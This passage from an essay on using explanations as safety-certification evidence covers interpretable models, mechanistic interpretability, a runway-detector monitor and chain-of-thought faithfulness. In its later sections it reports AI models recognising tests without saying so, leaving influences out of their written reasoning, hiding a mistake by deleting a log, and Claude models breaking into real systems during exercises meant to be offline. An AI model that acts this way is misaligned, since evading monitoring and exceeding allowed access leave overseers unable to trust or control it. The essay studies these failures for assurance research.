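Published examples provide little evidence of whether certification bodies accept post-hoc explanations. EASA's concept paper includes a landing guidance system from Daedalean and an automatic taxiing system from Boeing, but as demonstrators for testing parts of the guidance. The successes that Fresz and colleagues report came from finding errors, checking models during development and understanding data. None of these is an approval that relied on a post-hoc explanation. Approval files are often confidential, so such an approval could exist without outsiders knowing.

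The first developer to submit explanations as safety evidence might have to prove that the explanation method is reliable. In its conference paper, EASA says that AI-based tools may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. If people rely on the output for safety without verifying it, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. EASA does not apply this reasoning to explanation methods, but it could easily be applied to them. If a developer uses heat maps to choose which images to edit and then tests the network on the edited images, the tests check what the heat maps suggested. But a developer who submits heat maps as proof that a network has no shortcuts is relying on them without such a check, and an authority could reasonably ask for evidence that the method would have revealed a shortcut if there had been one.

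## Interpretable models, internal analysis and models' own accounts

An authority that distrusts heat maps could ask a developer for a different kind of explanation. The developer might build a model that people can follow, study the network's internal parts, or, for a language model, read the reasoning it writes before answering.

### The argument for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. A separate explanation can't match the model everywhere, because if it did, people could use the explanation instead of the model. If it matches 90% of the time, 10% of the explanations are wrong, and the reader doesn't know which ones. Even a correct explanation may leave out too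 much. Rudin shows two saliency maps for the same photo of a dog, one explaining the label "Siberian husky" and the other "transverse flute", and they look almost the same.

The point about matching the model works best against surrogates such as LIME. It doesn't apply to narrower statements such as counterfactuals, which can be entirely true of a model without replacing it.

Rudin also denies that opaque models are generally more accurate. When the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as age or number of past arrests, complex and simple models often perform about equally well. In a project Rudin worked on to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Being able to interpret the models improved predictions more than the choice of algorithm did, because the team could correct mistakes in the data.

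There may be a general reason for this. A limited amount of data can't single out one best model, so many different models may fit it almost equally well. Rudin calls these models the "Rashomon set" and suspects that the set is often large enough to include a simple one. This conjecture has to be checked for each problem by looking for a simple model that fits about as well.

### Three rules against 130 questions

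Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. An algorithm called CORELS produced this alternative from Florida records:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
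- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list $f$ that minimises the share of training cases it gets wrong plus a penalty for length:

$$\frac{\text{number of errors}}{n} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With $\lambda = 0.005$, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least half a percentage point. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) reports that lists learned with this setting averaged 66.5% accuracy across ten test sets, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. The standard deviations were nearly two percentage points, so the two were about equally accurate.

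The short rule list has practical advantages. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one mistake in a form with 130 entries is $1 - 0.99^{130}$, or about 73%. With three entries, it is about 3%. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, whereas anyone who reads the rule list can see that it leaves this out too.

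But this example shows only that a short list of rules can match a secret questionnaire, which is easier than matching a neural network. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says it would probably count as interpretable if the company published it. Both methods were wrong about a third of the time, and both wrongly predicted arrests much more often for Black people than for white people. A readable model makes such problems easier to find and debate, but doesn't remove them.

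The ventilator study by Jia and colleagues is a counterexample to the claim about accuracy, because the neural network clearly outperformed the interpretable models even though the inputs were meaningful clinical measurements. Rudin could reply that good interpretable models take more work to build, and that more work might have narrowed the gap. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites the opposing view that doctors must use whatever gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. That view is hard to dispute when the results come from patients, but results from a test set may be inflated because the model relied on a shortcut.

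Rudin proposes banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods were. A certifier could adopt the weaker rule without settling the general dispute, because the developer would have to show what it gained by using an opaque model.

### Images, language and long formulas

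Rudin's argument is harder to apply when the inputs are pixels, because a short list of rules about individual pixels would be useless. Rudin's collaborators therefore built "prototype networks". During training, a prototype network selects parts of training images as typical examples, such as the head of a blue jay. It then classifies a new image by adding up how similar the image's parts are to those examples. These comparisons are the model's actual computation, and Rudin reports that early prototype networks were about as accurate as the networks they were based on.

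Later assessments are mixed. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) says opaque models still typically do better on image tasks. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, found several studies in which prototype models matched opaque ones, though their design and training were more complex. Explanations that pointed to image parts or earlier cases appeared in 17 of 22 classification studies but in none of 27 segmentation studies, in which the model outlines something such as a tumour.

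A prototype network's comparisons may also mean less than they appear to. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, built a prototype network that identified bird species with 85% accuracy even though its prototypes were parts of cars. An opaque network still calculates the similarity, so "this part resembles that one" can be true by the network's measure but meaningless to a person, who will probably judge the resemblance by eye.

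Leonelli thinks the choice Rudin describes is no longer available in many fields, because nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) try a compromise in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Their company, Guide Labs, labelled training text with more than 33,000 concepts and built an eight-billion-parameter model with a layer for those concepts near the end. This layer adds the concepts' contributions together, so a reader can calculate exactly how much each concept raised or lowered the score of a possible word. The model came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

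This is good evidence that a model can be made partly interpretable without losing much performance, though the evidence comes from the company that makes the model. Most of the model is still an ordinary transformer, the usual type of network for language, and this part determines which concepts apply. DeepMind's eye-disease system had the same limitation, since an opaque network produced its readable map of the retina.

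*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) notes that deep decision trees and linear models with hundreds of features are hard to follow too, and Lipton points out that a compact neural network could be more transparent than either. The weights in a linear model can also mislead. For example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model includes old age, because older people are more likely both to be vaccinated and to catch flu.

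*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) argues that a short rule list can also need explaining. Suppose the Florida list predicts no arrest for a 30-year-old woman with one prior offence. The prediction comes from the last line, "otherwise", which gives no reason. The second and third rules don't apply because she has only one offence, and either her age or her sex is enough to exclude the first. So there are two equally correct short explanations, and she may care a good deal which one the court gives her.

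Where a good interpretable model exists, though, the faithfulness of its explanation is not in doubt. Reviewers still have to notice the model's faults, and people who could read a simple formula for apartment prices often missed its faults.

### Changing a network from the inside

Processing camera images currently requires opaque networks, so a developer may want to examine the network itself. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a trained network's internal parts, usually by changing them and measuring the effect on behaviour. It is post-hoc in that it takes place after training. Its explanations can be wrong, but researchers can test them by changing the parts they describe.

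Suppose researchers think a pedestrian detector represents white stripes as a direction $d$ in the numbers of one layer. If $z$ is the layer's output for an image and $d$ has length one, they can remove the stripes from the network's internal description without touching the image:

$$z' = z - (z \cdot d)\,d$$

They then run the rest of the network on $z'$. If the network no longer detects a pedestrian, it was probably relying on that direction. This method is most useful for properties that are hard to change by editing the input, such as haze or a language model's estimate of who the user is.

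Finding the direction is not enough to show that the network uses the information, because a tool can read information from a network that never uses it, as Madsen and colleagues note. The intervention also has two weaknesses. The altered numbers may be unlike any the network normally produces, as with greying out part of a picture, and the network may hold the same information somewhere else. A large effect is therefore better evidence that the network uses the information than no effect is that it doesn't.

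### Content and style in a runway detector

Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) at Stanford made the most detailed attempt to turn this kind of analysis into evidence for aviation, in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*. They trained a network that takes an image from a landing approach and marks four points on the runway, such as its corners. Another program can use these points to calculate the aircraft's position, but an error of more than two pixels can put the result hundreds of metres out.

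Valentin and colleagues accept that nobody can yet explain every decision of a deep network. Instead, they propose that the network should at least separate content, such as runway edges and markings, from style, such as colour and haze, and rely mostly on content.

The network divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. The researchers used an algorithm called K-SVD to find 512 directions, or features, from which they could rebuild these descriptions. If $z$ describes a patch, $d_j$ is a feature and $x_j$ is its strength, then

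$$z \approx x_1 d_1 + x_2 d_2 + \dots + x_{512}\, d_{512}$$

with no more than eight of the strengths different from zero. The result captured over 90% of the variation in a sample of patches.

To sort the features, they used the fact that their images came from four sources: a flight simulator, Google Earth Studio and two satellite map services. A runway has edges in all four, but the colours and textures differ. For each feature $j$, they measured the share of patches $p_j^s$ in which it was active for each source $s$, and calculated how much that share varied:

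$$CV_j = \frac{\text{standard deviation of } p_j^s \text{ across sources}}{\text{mean of } p_j^s \text{ across sources}}$$

The researchers classed features that varied less than the median as content and the rest as style. In the selection they inspected, content features responded to threshold markings, the edges of the tarmac and the horizon, while style features responded to things like rendering flaws.

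They then estimated how much the network's final step relied on each feature by multiplying the weight it gave the feature by the feature's average strength. Content features received 82% of the total. A second network, which was not pretrained on other images, scored nearly as high, at 80%, but was much less accurate. Its median error was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first network. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the score can't explain the difference in accuracy.

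The score also measures a feature's weight rather than its effect. The final step compares patches with each other, so a feature that is equally strong in every patch cancels out, however high its score. Switching features off one at a time would show which ones matter. This kind of intervention makes mechanistic evidence stronger than a heat map, but Valentin and colleagues leave it to future work.

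### A monitor for missing runways

The second part of the study is a monitor that would run during flight. EASA's guidance already leads developers to monitor inputs and outputs, and Valentin and colleagues want to monitor the network's internal representations as well. An image might be within the permitted conditions and produce a confident answer even though the network has not detected the features it normally uses. They call such an image "out of model scope", and the aircraft should discard the answer.

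The monitor first summarises the parts of the image that the network used most. It then sets $a_j$ to 1 if feature $j$ is active in the summary and 0 if not, and estimates the probability that the image is in scope:

$$p = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_j \beta_j a_j\Big), \qquad b \le 0,\quad \beta_j \ge 0$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Because $b$ can't be positive, the monitor treats an image as untrustworthy by default, and because no $\beta_j$ can be negative, an active feature can raise the probability but not lower it. A penalty on the weights keeps the number of features small.

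The researchers tested it on images containing a runway and on crops of the same images that left out all four runway corners. It ranked a randomly chosen image with a runway above one without a runway 96% of the time, using about 34 of the 512 features. About 78% of those were content features, compared with 50% for a random choice.

A reviewer could read the monitor's 34 weights, so the monitor is close to the kind of model Rudin recommends, although its inputs come from an opaque network. The test was fairly easy, however, because the monitor only had to detect that a runway was missing, not that the network had marked the wrong place on a runway that was there. A taxiway with similar edges and markings might also activate many of the same features. A 96% success rate at ranking pairs of images falls far short of the standard for large aircraft, which allows no more than one catastrophic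 failure in a billion flight hours.

Valentin and colleagues list three further steps towards evidence fit for certification:

- **A formal specification of which features should count as content.** At present a feature qualifies by appearing in all four sources. If all four showed only clear skies, a feature that responded to clear skies would qualify too.
- **An analysis of what the 512 features cover.** The variation they fail to capture might include something dangerous.
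- **A check that the results are stable when developers retrain the network.** Otherwise a reviewer might have to start again with every new version.

They also studied only one task and one type of network. Still, unlike heat maps, the first step would give a reviewer a written statement of what the network ought to rely on, made before anyone looks at the results.

### The reasons a language model writes down

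Many large language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before giving an answer. This is another sense of "explanation", and it doesn't fit the usual definition of post-hoc, because the model itself produces the text before the answer, and the answer can depend on the text.

However, the text need not contain everything that influenced the answer. Madsen and colleagues warn that it may give a plausible reason with no connection to the computation behind the answer. Researchers can test for omissions by planting a cause. They ask a question with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favours answer C, and keep the cases in which the hint changes the answer to C. The omission rate is then

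$$\Pr(\text{reasoning does not mention the hint} \mid \text{the hint changed the answer})$$

If the hint changed 200 answers and the model mentioned it in 60 of them, the omission rate would be 70%. A reader who saw only the reasoning would be misled about what influenced most of these answers, even if every sentence in it was true. A low rate would be encouraging only for influences as simple as a hint.

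Newer models may leave more of their reasoning unwritten. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings concern what models can do without writing it down, not how often they omit the real reason for an answer, but readers have less chance to catch a problem when a model needs to write less.

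Written reasoning is still useful for finding faults. If a model writes that it plans to delete a log file to hide a mistake, a developer can check whether it did. A transcript with no such plan is much weaker evidence that the model had no reason to hide anything.

### Internal analysis before a model's release

Developers have begun to look inside models for what their text leaves out. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report that accompanies the model, describes internal analyses that included large-scale monitoring of the network's activity during part of its training. Yalvaçer reports in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that the company looked for signs that the model had recognised a test without saying so, then suppressed those signs to see whether the model behaved differently. The runway study still lacks an intervention of this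 kind.

An audit of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, shows how such analysis can change how a test result is interpreted. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used two other language models. One describes the audited model's internal numbers in ordinary English, and the other tries to recover the numbers from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate recovery, so the description has to carry information about the numbers.

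Before release, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so. The descriptions are themselves post-hoc explanations, and their training doesn't directly reward faithfulness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked the findings with other methods, such as changing the prompt.

The finding matters because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test scenarios. By the rule of thumb $3/n$, a reviewer could be 95% confident that it misbehaves in at most 0.3% of similar situations. But if the model had recognised 900 of the scenarios as tests without saying so, only the other 100 would be reliable evidence of its ordinary behaviour, and the bound would rise to 3%.

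Evidence from behaviour has had a clearer effect on Anthropic's published conclusions. In its *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during exercises that were supposed to have no internet access. The company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth. Lindsey counts the investigation of these incidents among the interpretability team's work, so internal analysis helped Anthropic study the failures after other methods had found them.

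### Showing that something is absent

Valentin and colleagues expect mechanistic interpretability to become a practical part of aviation safety cases. Lee and colleagues include mechanistic evidence among their seven families of evidence for AI safety cases. But they say arguments that depend on understanding each component can't be fully applied to large neural networks, because nobody can interpret the internal mechanisms in that much detail.

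The difficulty is greatest when a safety case depends on a claim that something is absent. Researchers who find a feature for "this is a test" and show that suppressing it changes the model's behaviour have good evidence that the feature exists and matters. If they find no feature for deceiving users, the model may not have one, their method may have missed it, or it may become active only in situations that nobody has tried.

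Developers already make claims of this kind. One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour broadly is "very unlikely" to exist without the company knowing about it. It rests on four narrower claims about experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the training of the models in question, and the assessment of their alignment. Each is worded only as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on the four having different weaknesses. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which could affect more than one of the four claims.

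Supporters of mechanistic evidence can reply that a safety case needs to show that a fault is unlikely enough, not prove that it is absent. They can also test their methods on models with known faults. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents given the English descriptions did better than those without them, and could succeed even when they couldn't see the model's training data.

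This is the right kind of evidence, and it is more than most users of heat maps have. If a method found 95 of 100 planted faults, a clean result on another model would be some evidence that the model had no such faults. But faults that arise by accident may be harder to find than those researchers plant. That doubt may be tolerable for a modest claim about a limited system. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to provide reliable assurance for the most dangerous future systems, and mechanistic interpretability has not solved that problem. Lindsey says Anthropic's team has moved from its long-term aim of understanding networks fully towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

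### Proof, and what it costs

Formal verification, which Kumar used to check the earthquake model against rules, can show that something is absent, but neural networks are harder to verify. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) recount in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that a program called Reluplex proved ten properties of early aircraft collision-avoidance networks, but that the computation it needs grows exponentially with network size. A later comparison found no tool that could both handle large networks and always reach an answer.

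Christensen and colleagues avoid the problem by using very small networks. Their collision-avoidance systems start from a large table that lists the right advice for each combination of distance, angle and other quantities. Such tables can take up gigabytes, too much for current aircraft computers. A network with three to five hidden layers of roughly 50 to 100 units each can reproduce at least 97% of the entries. The developers check every entry and store the ones the network gets wrong in a small extra table, which the system uses in those cases. The developers can therefore show that the combination gives the right advice at every point in the original table without knowing how the network works.

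"Right" here means only that the advice agrees with the table. The check covers only the listed points, not the continuous values between them, and the full tables for real aircraft are up to 10,000 times larger than those in the study.

| Approach | What it can establish | For what size of system | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | How the model gets from input to output | A few rules or inputs; in larger models, only the readable part | That the rules are sound and that reviewers would notice if they were not |
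| Mechanistic interpretability | That a feature exists and, after an intervention, that behaviour depends on it | Any size, but only in part | That the network has no dangerous feature that researchers missed |
| Stated reasoning | What the model wrote before it answered | Large language models | That nothing else influenced the answer |
| Formal verification | That a network obeys an exact rule for every input in a stated range | Small networks, or small regions of a larger one's inputs | That the rule is the right one, and anything outside the range |

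Formal verification gives the strongest guarantee in the table, but someone must first write the rule to be proved. For collision avoidance, engineers could use the table of correct advice as the specification. Pedestrian detection has no such specification, so a program might prove that slightly brightening a particular image never changes the detector's answer, but not that the detector recognises pedestrians.
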